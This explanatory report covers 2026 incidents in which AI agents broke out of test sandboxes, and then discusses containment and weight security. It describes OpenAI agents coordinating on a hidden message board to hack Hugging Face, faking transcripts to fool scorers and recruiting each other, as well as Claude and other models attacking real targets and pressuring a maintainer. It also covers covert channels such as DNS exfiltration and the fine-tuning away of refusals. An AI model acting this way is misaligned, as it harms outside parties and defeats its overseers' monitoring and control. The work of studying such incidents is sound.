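The message board gave the agents a shared memory that OpenAI hadn't set up and, for most of the time, wasn't watching. An agent's discoveries normally disappear when its run ends, but credentials on the board stayed available to hundreds of other agents. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that agent went on to coordinate the work of hundreds of others.

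Rebuilding the server on 6 July erased the first board, but the models could still create another. OpenAI had trained the main model while the first board existed and found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, which probably made a second board an obvious idea.

Training had also rewarded agents for smaller break-ins. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way into where the original was stored and copied it.

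OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. These findings add to Meinke's explanation of the break-in, because the models had already earned rewards for breaking through the limits of their workspace.

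### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outsiders, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

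OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, so the 1,200 were at most about 6% of them. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack began, more than 90% joined in. An agent's behavior therefore seems to have depended a great deal on whether it found the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could cheat by calculating the right answer to any task without attacking anything. They didn't submit these flags because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer, the program that marks the test, to check how each agent had obtained its flag. They attacked Hugging Face to get around this check. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the calculated flags would have received full marks.

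They hoped that Hugging Face held records or code that would show how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classify the reasons they gave. Most agents had several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
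| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to restart the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. According to the third row, two-thirds of the agents showed a general interest in credentials and infrastructure, beyond what their task required. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts such an interest, and here it appeared in agents whose goal was to pass a test within a few days.

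### Agents that worked for the group

Many agents set aside their own tasks. One had been working on a way to tamper with the scorer. When the first Hugging Face exploit appeared, it dropped that work, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. Another, which became one of the main coordinators, reasoned that its large remaining budget could "help broader ecosystem."

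Some agents went further and risked failing their own tests. An agent can't normally learn how the scorer works, because its run ends when it submits an answer. Agents on the board recruited others that were about to run out of budget to leave behind scripts that would report on the scorer after they had submitted. The recruited agents gained nothing from this. Others crashed the program they were supposed to attack to find out whether an easier version would load in its place. One agent agreed to crash its program but then tried to delay. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the information would save hundreds of other agents.

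The agent had little to lose because it had already seen the calculated flag. The agents called this being "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify any agent whose record showed the flag too early. Some of the sacrifices were therefore smaller than they looked, though one agent gave up a very large remaining budget.

### Agents that refused

Most agents showed no doubt in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. The test's instructions limited them to the specified vulnerability. One agent acknowledged that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

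A few agents held back. One worked out that another agent was using malicious datasets to break in, and decided not to take part. A second had credentials that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It did neither, but it continued with the rest of the attack.

In the oddest case, an agent found that it could send email from the rented test environment and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. The agent that objected had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and built the first malicious dataset. Its training seems to have deterred it from manipulating people much more effectively than from breaking into computers.

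No agent warned a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of those agents dismissed the idea because it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Agents that raised concerns sometimes did so on the message board.

### How far the investigation could go

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, although OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days. The transcripts available on the second visit covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and coverage did not exceed 90% until the third visit. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of AI use for the analysis.

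Under the agreed scope, the investigators couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. As a result, no one outside OpenAI has checked its explanation of how training contributed. Nearly all the investigators' data came from 7 to 13 July, so they didn't study the first message board or the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

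They also had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had encrypted and closed to its own researchers as well. This meant they could only read what it had written, not rerun it with a changed situation to see which details affected its behaviour.

The records were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

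Some of the transcripts were unreliable. Agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked results. All the fakes investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and they seldom reasoned about hiding anything from people. The figures on scale are probably sound, since they come from counting messages and tracing a sample to their authors. The findings on motive are less certain because they depend on an AI model's interpretation of what other AI models wrote.

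### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led to others. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the first three of the four break-ins it has found in its cybersecurity tests. Each Claude model was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Anthropic's alignment assessment of the cybersecurity incidents describes three different failures. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. In another, an internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It broke into several accounts before it realised its mistake and stopped. It may have stopped only by luck, because it usually carried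 on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude's reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that interpretation. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that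 the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which the company calls biased reasoning, and that all the models had been reckless.

These experiments are the most informative part of the three cases because they change one thing at a time. They show that a model's stated belief that it is in a simulation can be a poor guide to what would make it stop. In a simulated version of the same scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

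### The UK institute's test

In AISI's July test, the agents had internet access, so they did not need to escape. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as it usually did when measuring a model's full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
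|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used accounts under several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its security staff saw data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

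The runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same test, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained effort. The rate of 9 runs in 43 may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start something like this by itself.

A configuration error made the task look impossible in some runs, as with ExploitGym, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

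In simulated replays of the test, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often. Mythos 5 could evidently predict the harm, but this ability had little effect on what it did during a task.

### Were the tests to blame?

One reading is that these events were mainly failures of test design. OpenAI set its agents impossible tasks, Anthropic's tests had an unintended open connection, and AISI tested models trained in hacking, with open internet access and no filters. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets under those conditions.

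After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the harness (the software around the model) and system prompt (its standing instructions) from OpenAI's commercial products could reduce that tendency by a factor of more than 100, compared with the brief instructions it gives research models. A large part of the behaviour therefore depended on software and instructions that a developer can change quickly.

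A hundredfold cut in the breakout rate gives less protection when agents can communicate, because one agent can share what it finds with the others. Suppose that 20% of agents would break out under the brief instructions and 0.2% under the commercial ones. Among 10,000 agents, about 20 would still break out, and the chance that none would is 0.998^10,000, or about two in a billion. In July, one agent found the credentials and hundreds used them. OpenAI's figure also describes what the commercial set-up can achieve in early experiments, and developers often train and test models without that set-up.

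Better test design would have prevented all three cases. The design flaws gave the agents the opportunity, but they don't explain why Mythos 5 continued when the evidence of a real target became clearer, or why agents broke the rules in AISI's solvable runs. OpenAI also admits that, in training runs this large, it can't easily ensure that every task has a legitimate solution. Agents will probably keep encountering impossible tasks, in ordinary work as well as in tests.

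### Was it only reward hacking?

OpenAI classes the incident as reward hacking, a problem it has studied for a decade, made worse by more persistent models with stronger tools. Most of the evidence fits this explanation. The agents were trying to pass the test, and nearly all of those sampled joined the attack to learn about the scorer. On this view, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had the same fault as the game-playing agent that spun its boat in circles, but they could do much more damage.

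The sacrifices are harder to explain as reward-seeking. An agent that cared only about its own score would have read the board, taken what it needed and contributed nothing, but the investigators saw little of this free-riding. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, where helping other agents is beneficial, and that the habit spread to unofficial channels. This is plausible, and it would mean the agents were following habits from training more than calculating how to earn the most reward for themselves. It would also make a group of agents harder to predict from tests of a single agent, which has no other agents to cooperate with.

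### Were the agents rogue?

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the case a "rogue AI incident." One objection is that "rogue" suggests a system that has abandoned its orders to pursue its own goals, while these agents were trying to do what their testers had asked. Anthropic emphasizes this about its own cases, in which the models kept working on the exercise and, in some cases, tried to end the task. AISI likewise says its agent acted to solve the challenge it had been set.

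The objection is correct about the agents' final goal, and this affects the choice of remedy. A developer has to find and remove a hostile aim if an agent has developed one, but better instructions and training may help a lot if the agent is pursuing its assigned aim by unacceptable means, as OpenAI's experiment with its commercial set-up suggests.

But "pursuing an assigned task" is too generous a description of the agents at OpenAI, because their task included a rule about which vulnerability to use and they knowingly broke it. By 11 July, many were taking assignments from other agents and gathering access for a group that no person had created. They were still trying to pass the test, but they no longer followed the limits that came with it. Hugging Face would have found it hard to distinguish their behavior from that of agents with a hostile aim.

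### How close was it to a loss of control?

OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. People could still stop the agents without unacceptable consequences, so it wasn't a loss of control in the strict sense. Hugging Face shut them out, and OpenAI ended the tests on the day of the alert and shut down the model within the week. The investigators didn't report any agent trying to prevent its shutdown, and several agents ended their own runs early to help the others.

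However, people could stop the agents only once they knew what was happening. It took OpenAI nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had also tried to fix the problem earlier by rebuilding the package server on 6 July, but agents were back on the internet within about two days.

The attack also lost much of its force before anyone acted against it. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs, but couldn't identify it. The remaining agents continued for a day and a half, until their stolen credentials stopped working.

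## What containment requires and why usefulness works against it

By late May 2026, OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their sandbox through the server that fetched their software. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that this server was the only network route OpenAI allowed them.

Containment means keeping an agent's effects inside a boundary, whatever the agent tries. To say that an agent is contained is therefore to make a claim about every channel between it and the world, and a single open channel makes the claim false. The channels include at least:

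- the network, including services that only look up addresses or fetch files;
- software and hardware that the agent shares with other programs;
- other agents, which may have access that it lacks;
- people who read its output and may act on it.

Containment differs from alignment and monitoring. Suppose again that an administrator's password would help the invoice agent finish its job. If the agent is aligned, it doesn't use the password even when it could. If it is contained, the password isn't in any folder it can read, and the reporting server refuses connections from its machine. If the agent is monitored, someone notices when it uses the password, perhaps in time to stop it.

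Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes containment as limiting what an agent can do, rather than supervising what it does. Willison (2026) quotes the company's example that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak out of it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds a "creative" path. Containment is attractive because it is an inability argument, so it doesn't depend on knowing what the agent wants or whether it recognised a test.

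Containment still needs some help from monitoring, because developers often learn that they overlooked a channel only when they see something come through it. Ritika Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people can't contain what they can't see. That is a little too strong, because a closed connection stays closed even when no one is watching.

### Lampson's confinement problem

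Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem long before capable AI systems existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it doesn't pass the data to the program's owner.

Some leaks are obvious, such as the program saving the data in a file that its owner can read or sending the owner a message. Less obviously, if the owner bills the customer for using the program, the program can encode information in the amount. If the computer stops one program from opening a file while another is writing to it, a program can signal a 1 by holding a file open and a 0 by closing it, and the owner's program can read the signal by trying to open the file. A program can also vary how heavily it uses the machine while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson called this last kind a covert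 channel, meaning one not intended for passing information at all.

Agents now find such routes themselves. Green reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS to reach an outside chatbot. DNS is the system that looks up the internet address for a name. An agent can put a message in the name it looks up, and whoever runs the server for that name can put a reply in the answer.

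The surest rule is to forbid a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", since even reading a file requires calling the operating system. A weaker rule is that any program it calls must be either trustworthy or confined as well. OpenAI's package server was neither, because it could reach the internet and it stored text from one agent where others could read it.

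Covert channels need a different remedy. The operator can force the program's visible effects to follow a fixed pattern, for example by slowing it down so that every job takes the same time. This is inefficient, so Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead. If an operator cuts a leak to one bit per second, a 16-character password, at 8 bits per character, would still get out in about two minutes, but a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 250,000 years. Limiting capacity could therefore stop an agent from copying itself out while doing almost nothing to protect a password.

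Lampson assumed that the confined program had very little connection to the outside. It kept no information between calls, served the customer who called it, and ran on an operating system that the customer trusted. A long-horizon agent is designed to keep information between calls, because it needs its notes to finish a two-day job. Lampson was also concerned only with data getting out, but an agent can do damage by acting even if it reveals nothing.

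### Putting an AI system in a box

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed the same idea, which he called "boxing", for an AI system far more intelligent than people. Physical boxing leaves the system only a few chosen ways to act on the world. According to an account of the book published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, even a computer without a network connection might generate radio waves by moving electrons in its processor, so the box might need to be a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks such waves. Informational boxing limits what the system can tell people. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary, Bostrom noted that the system has to interact with the world to be useful, and that small interactions are hard to eliminate.

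Bostrom's box has hardly any connections, so the people guarding it become its main channel to the outside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Justin Corwin tested this channel by playing a boxed superintelligence and trying to talk a human guard into letting them out. According to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky ran five of these experiments and Corwin ran 26, and the guards gave in on many occasions but not all. This is weak evidence about AI systems, because the players were people and Yudkowsky never published the conversations. But it suggests that a guard who has to listen to arguments can't be relied on to keep an AI contained.

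The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed restricting a boxed system to yes-or-no answers. Twenty such answers can convey only one of about a million possible messages, which is too few for much of an argument and far too few for a working computer program.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, brought the discussion closer to real software. They saw containment as a way to test systems safely until developers could give them better safety properties, and not as a long-term solution. They sorted the methods by how much they interfere with the work:

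- **Light containment** uses convenient tools such as firewalls, software sandboxes and virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones.
- **Medium containment** adds costs that a responsible developer would accept, such as constant outside supervision, or wiping whatever the system has learned about its researchers between runs.
- **Heavy containment** should hold even against a superintelligence. Examples are shuffled yes-or-no answers and running the whole system in encrypted form.

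Babcock and colleagues expected competition to rule out heavy containment, because a developer who used it would fall behind. They also didn't expect light containment to hold a superintelligence. Critical vulnerabilities had been discovered within the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they checked.

Much weaker systems have since borne out the second worry. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits on an experiment with OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber. The firm's tester had suspected that the model would get out of a virtual machine, and "the frequency and manner of its success removed all doubt." Harmless-looking conveniences, such as giving the virtual machine a display, created more exploitable weaknesses.

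Babcock and colleagues imagined a laboratory whose computers connect to each other but not to the internet. Its researchers control everything the AI system reads, and only a few trained people talk to it. Babcock and colleagues warned that physical disconnection still wouldn't stop the system from tampering with its test results, monitors or hardware. A commercial agent in 2026, by contrast, reads the open web and works for thousands of untrained customers.

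### What the impossibility proof covers

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. The paper defines a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. This is more demanding than keeping the machine's effects inside a boundary. The strategy needs a procedure, called Harm, that takes any program and any input and always correctly determines, in finite time, whether running the program on that input will harm anyone.

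They prove that no such procedure exists by connecting it to the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Take any program $T$ with an input $I$, and build a new program with two instructions:

1. Run $T$ on $I$.
2. Harm people.

$T$ runs isolated from the outside world, so it does no harm itself. The computer reaches the second instruction only if $T$ stops, so the new program harms people exactly when $T$ stops. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether $T$ stops. Since this would work for every $T$ and $I$, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

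For example, $T$ could search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. To decide whether the combined program is dangerous, Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that no such number exists.

The proof is valid, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure gives the right answer for all programs, which still leaves room for someone to find the right answer for a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues say the same of the halting problem. They also point out that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly one password. Programmers still write password checks and can prove that a given check works, because they build it to be easy to verify.

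A safety check also doesn't have to decide every case. If it blocks every program it can't prove harmless, it will block some harmless programs but never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly conclude that any practical method must have an error rate above zero, but the errors can all be harmless programs that were blocked, which makes the system less useful without making it dangerous.

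The proof also assumes that the machine has an operation that harms people. A sandbox is an attempt to remove all such operations, so that nobody has to predict which ones the program will use. If it succeeds, Harm can simply return "no" for every program. Building such a sandbox requires finding every operation that could lead to harm, which is hard, but Turing's theorem doesn't make it impossible.

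Another way around the result is to restrict designs to ones that people can check. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, already does this for some safety-critical software, such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues object that it works only for very restricted programs and inputs, while a system meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need information about the whole world. This is a good objection to verifying the agent, but a weaker one to verifying the sandbox, which is far smaller and doesn't need that information.

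Even a verified sandbox protects only against what its specification covers. A proof that OpenAI's package server stored and returned files correctly would not have revealed that agents could use folder names to send messages.

An earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), acknowledges that people run billions of ordinary programs with no formal guarantee of safety and are confident enough in practice. It questions whether this confidence should extend to a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a system might be able to do, not on the theorem, which applies equally to a phone app.

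### Why useful agents have more ways out

Closing a channel often removes something that made the agent useful. Anthropic says that in May 2025 it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. A year later that level of access was routine, and the company's developers were more productive as a result. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 30 experts, describes the same tradeoff for users, who are exposed to more risk by the permissions that give an agent more autonomy.

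The trade-off is easiest to see by comparing three systems.

| System | What it can deliver | Main ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed question-answerer | Advice and untested code | The person who reads the answer or runs the code |
| Coding agent with a package server | Tested, working software | Flaws in the sandbox, the server, other agents that use it, and the delivered code |
| Office agent with email | Finished business with other people | Every recipient, and every account it can log in to |

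Suppose the online shop had used a sealed question-answerer to move its invoices. The system could write a conversion script but couldn't run the 2,000 tests. An employee would have to copy the script out, run it and type the 40 error messages back in, then repeat this for the time zone mistake. The system would lose most of its ability to find and repair its own errors, and long tasks depend on that ability. The seal also wouldn't be perfect, because an employee who runs a script without understanding it gives the system access to the shop's database.

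The coding agent can run the tests itself. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a summary of Anthropic's post, notes that coding agents are of limited use without access to files, a command line and a network. An operator could replace the package server with a separate, read-only collection of approved software for each agent. That would have prevented OpenAI's message board. But an agent that needed anything else would have to wait for a person, and the trouble at OpenAI began when an agent couldn't get a file it needed.

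Many operators compromise by letting an agent connect only to approved addresses. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Security Reaches a Turning Point* describes how this failed at Anthropic. An attacker planted a file in an agent's workspace that contained instructions and a hidden key to the attacker's own account on an approved service. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload data to that account. The sandbox worked as designed, but approving an address in effect approves everything that the service behind it can do.

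The office agent is the hardest to contain because its job is to write to outsiders. Its operator can easily block an address, but blocking harmful messages while letting useful ones through is harder. Someone has to judge, for instance, whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine. This is a small version of the question Harm was supposed to answer. Anyone who can email the agent can also try to give it instructions.

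Such an agent usually holds passwords as well. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, argues in comments to the US standards agency NIST that whoever takes over the agent gains access to every account whose credentials it holds. An agent pursuing the wrong goal wouldn't need to break in, because its access is already authorised. It could gradually collect data and credentials through individually permitted steps without setting off an alarm. Permissions and human approvals can limit the agent's access and actions, but they slow it down somewhat.

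Some open channels don't make agents more useful. Separate logins on OpenAI's package server would have served the agents' official work as well as the shared login did. Green adds that when OpenAI rebuilt the server in July, it didn't patch an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. A developer can fix faults like these without making its agents less capable, and should do so before concluding that it has to choose between safety and usefulness.

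### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

A sandbox that nearly always holds may still fail when many agents test it. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of getting out, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one breach in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.1% and $n$ = 1,200, roughly the number of agents on OpenAI's main message board, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the Trail of Bits experiment suggests it is much too low for an ordinary virtual machine.

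To keep the total risk of a breach over 1,200 attempts below 1%, the risk per attempt would have to be under about one in 120,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 360,000 test attempts without a breach. This is consistent with the report in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) that labs can no longer guarantee that their agents won't escape under current systems.

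Real attempts aren't fully independent. Copies of one model tend to try the same things, so either many of them find a flaw or none does. In the extreme case, the chance of any breach is only 0.1%, but a breach would let out all 1,200 agents because they would all find the same flaw. The expected number of escapes is still 1.2, the same as if the attempts were independent.

Many more agents are likely to escape if they share discoveries. Suppose the 1,200 agents make their attempts one after another, each with a 0.1% chance of escaping, and the first to succeed tells the rest how, so that every later attempt succeeds too. The chance of at least one escape is still 70%, but the expected number of escapes rises from 1.2 to about 500.

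A second layer of containment can greatly reduce the risk of a breach. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of getting through each of two independent layers, its chance of getting through both is one in a million. Over 1,200 attempts, the chance of at least one breach falls from 70% with one layer to about 0.12% with two.

The layers have to fail for different reasons, though. Suppose that on one attempt in 10,000 an agent finds a single flaw that lets it through both layers, perhaps in an operating system they share. The chance of a breach over 1,200 attempts would be about 11%, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. This is why Babcock and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of protection instead of several products of the same kind.

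Agents that save their progress can also undo most of the benefit of layering. Suppose an agent that gets through the first layer leaves the way open, so that later agents can start at the second. A full breach then needs only two successes anywhere among the 1,200 attempts, instead of two in the same attempt. This raises its chance from 0.12% to about 34%, although each layer is as strong as before.

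Babcock and colleagues proposed tripwires partly for this reason. These are automatic checks that shut the system down when they detect something suspicious, such as code running where it shouldn't. If the operator then restores everything to a clean state, the next agent has to start again from the first layer. Babcock and colleagues also warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to be giving false alarms. OpenAI let its test continue after the alert of 27 June.

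## Why the capability is hard to withdraw once it exists

OpenAI ended the July 2026 incident by stopping its agents and locking away the model that most of them ran on. This worked because the weights had never left OpenAI's computers. If an agent had copied them elsewhere, stopping the runs would not have affected the copy.

Whether people can withdraw a capability depends on the form it takes, which can be a running agent, a set of weights, a published method, or a system that an economy depends on.

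| What exists | How people could undo it | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| A running agent | End its run and cancel its passwords and accounts | Nobody can find the machines it runs on, or nobody has authority over them |
| A set of weights | Delete or lock up every copy | Someone else has a copy and keeps it |
| A published method | Restrict the chips or data it needs, or let the know-how die out | Many people know the method and have what it needs |
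| An economy that depends on the system | Switch to a substitute | The substitute takes longer to arrive than people can wait |

Stopping an agent or deleting its weights may leave in place what is needed to restore the capability. If an online shop stops its invoice agent, the agent's developer can start another copy in seconds. If the developer deletes the weights, its researchers still know how to train a replacement, and the shop still needs someone to do its invoices.

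### Stolen weights

A model's weights are easy to copy, even though they are expensive to produce. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send at a billion bits per second. The owner still has the original, so nothing is visibly missing. Developers can slow a thief by limiting outgoing traffic, which Anthropic began doing in May 2025. At ten million bits per second, the same file would take more than nine days, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing the theft.

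*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out what protection would require. It describes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Largest budget assumed for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity | $10,000 |
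| 3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

RAND thought that reaching level 5 would take years of further research and help from national security agencies. The levels describe human attackers, and they don't fit an agent working inside a developer well. Such an agent already has a login, as an insider does, and its weights have to be loaded on some machine nearby for it to run. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that attacked the company's systems in July gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The agents weren't seeking the weights, but OpenAI has since tightened access to those too.

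### Open release and distillation

A developer may also publish its weights on purpose. Customers can then inspect the model, adapt it and run it on private data, and no supplier can cut them off. That lack of central control also makes a recall almost certain to fail. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and a government has a 99.9% chance of getting each copy deleted. The chance of deleting them all would be 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

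A government can still stop the next release, but that wouldn't affect the copies people already have. In late 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in its list of featured work that Beijing had announced draft export controls that might signal a move away from open weights. Such a move would matter a great deal because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

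Distillation transfers a capability to another model without copying the weights. A developer sends a stronger model many tasks, records its answers and written reasoning, and trains a weaker model to produce the same text. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the developer needs only the outputs that the stronger model's ordinary customers receive.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how effective distillation can be. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own larger model, R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics contest, close to R1's 80%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model directly by reinforcement learning, it solved only 47%.

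Skill at long tasks should be harder to distil than skill at contest problems, because the copier needs records of whole jobs, including the mistakes and repairs. Those records cost more, but perhaps not enough to deter anyone. At $440 for a job of 500 calls, 10,000 records would cost $4.4 million. A supplier can hide the model's reasoning or ban accounts that make suspiciously large purchases. These measures slow copying and make the copy worse, but the supplier may struggle to spot a copier whose requests look like any other customer's.

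### Why safeguards come off

A downloaded model doesn't come with the developer's filters or account bans. It keeps its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but the new owner can train that away.

The owner collects examples of harmful requests paired with helpful answers, then continues training until the model answers in the same way. This is much cheaper than the original training because the model already has the knowledge, and the new training only has to remove its tendency to refuse. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model on one graphics chip for less than $200. Their version refused about 1% of harmful requests.

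Leaving hazardous texts out of the original training data is a more lasting safeguard, because the new owner then has to supply the missing knowledge. It doesn't help much with long-horizon ability, because that ability doesn't come from a particular set of texts that a developer could remove.

Retraining also undermines any argument that an open-weight model is safe because of how it tends to behave. Tests may show that a model stops when asked and leaves other people's passwords alone, but the results apply only to the version the developer released. Once people can download the weights, the only safety arguments that still hold are those based on what the model is unable to do, and these get weaker as people build better harnesses and add more training.

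### How long a lead lasts

In late 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. Epoch AI had put the average gap at about three months in October 2025. Such a gap can look big when measured by ability. If the longest horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, a model six months behind would have a horizon of

$$\frac{27}{2^{6/3.6}} \approx 8.5 \text{ hours}$$

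That is less than a third of the leader's, but open models would still catch up with today's leader in six months if they improved as fast as closed ones. They might fall behind that pace if China restricts releases or developers get better at preventing distillation.

A developer that withdraws a dangerous model gains roughly as much time as its lead over models that nobody can withdraw. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will "soon" match the abilities seen in July. A delay of months is worthwhile if people use it to repair the software that such models would attack.

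### What an agent needs to keep itself running

Stolen or released weights do nothing until someone runs them, and it would be more alarming if an agent ran them. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape, which remains hypothetical, from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, both of which agents have done. The newsletter Hyperdimensional likewise notes that in July the agents got onto the internet but never copied their weights or looked for other computers to run on. As a last resort, someone could have unplugged the machines they were running on.

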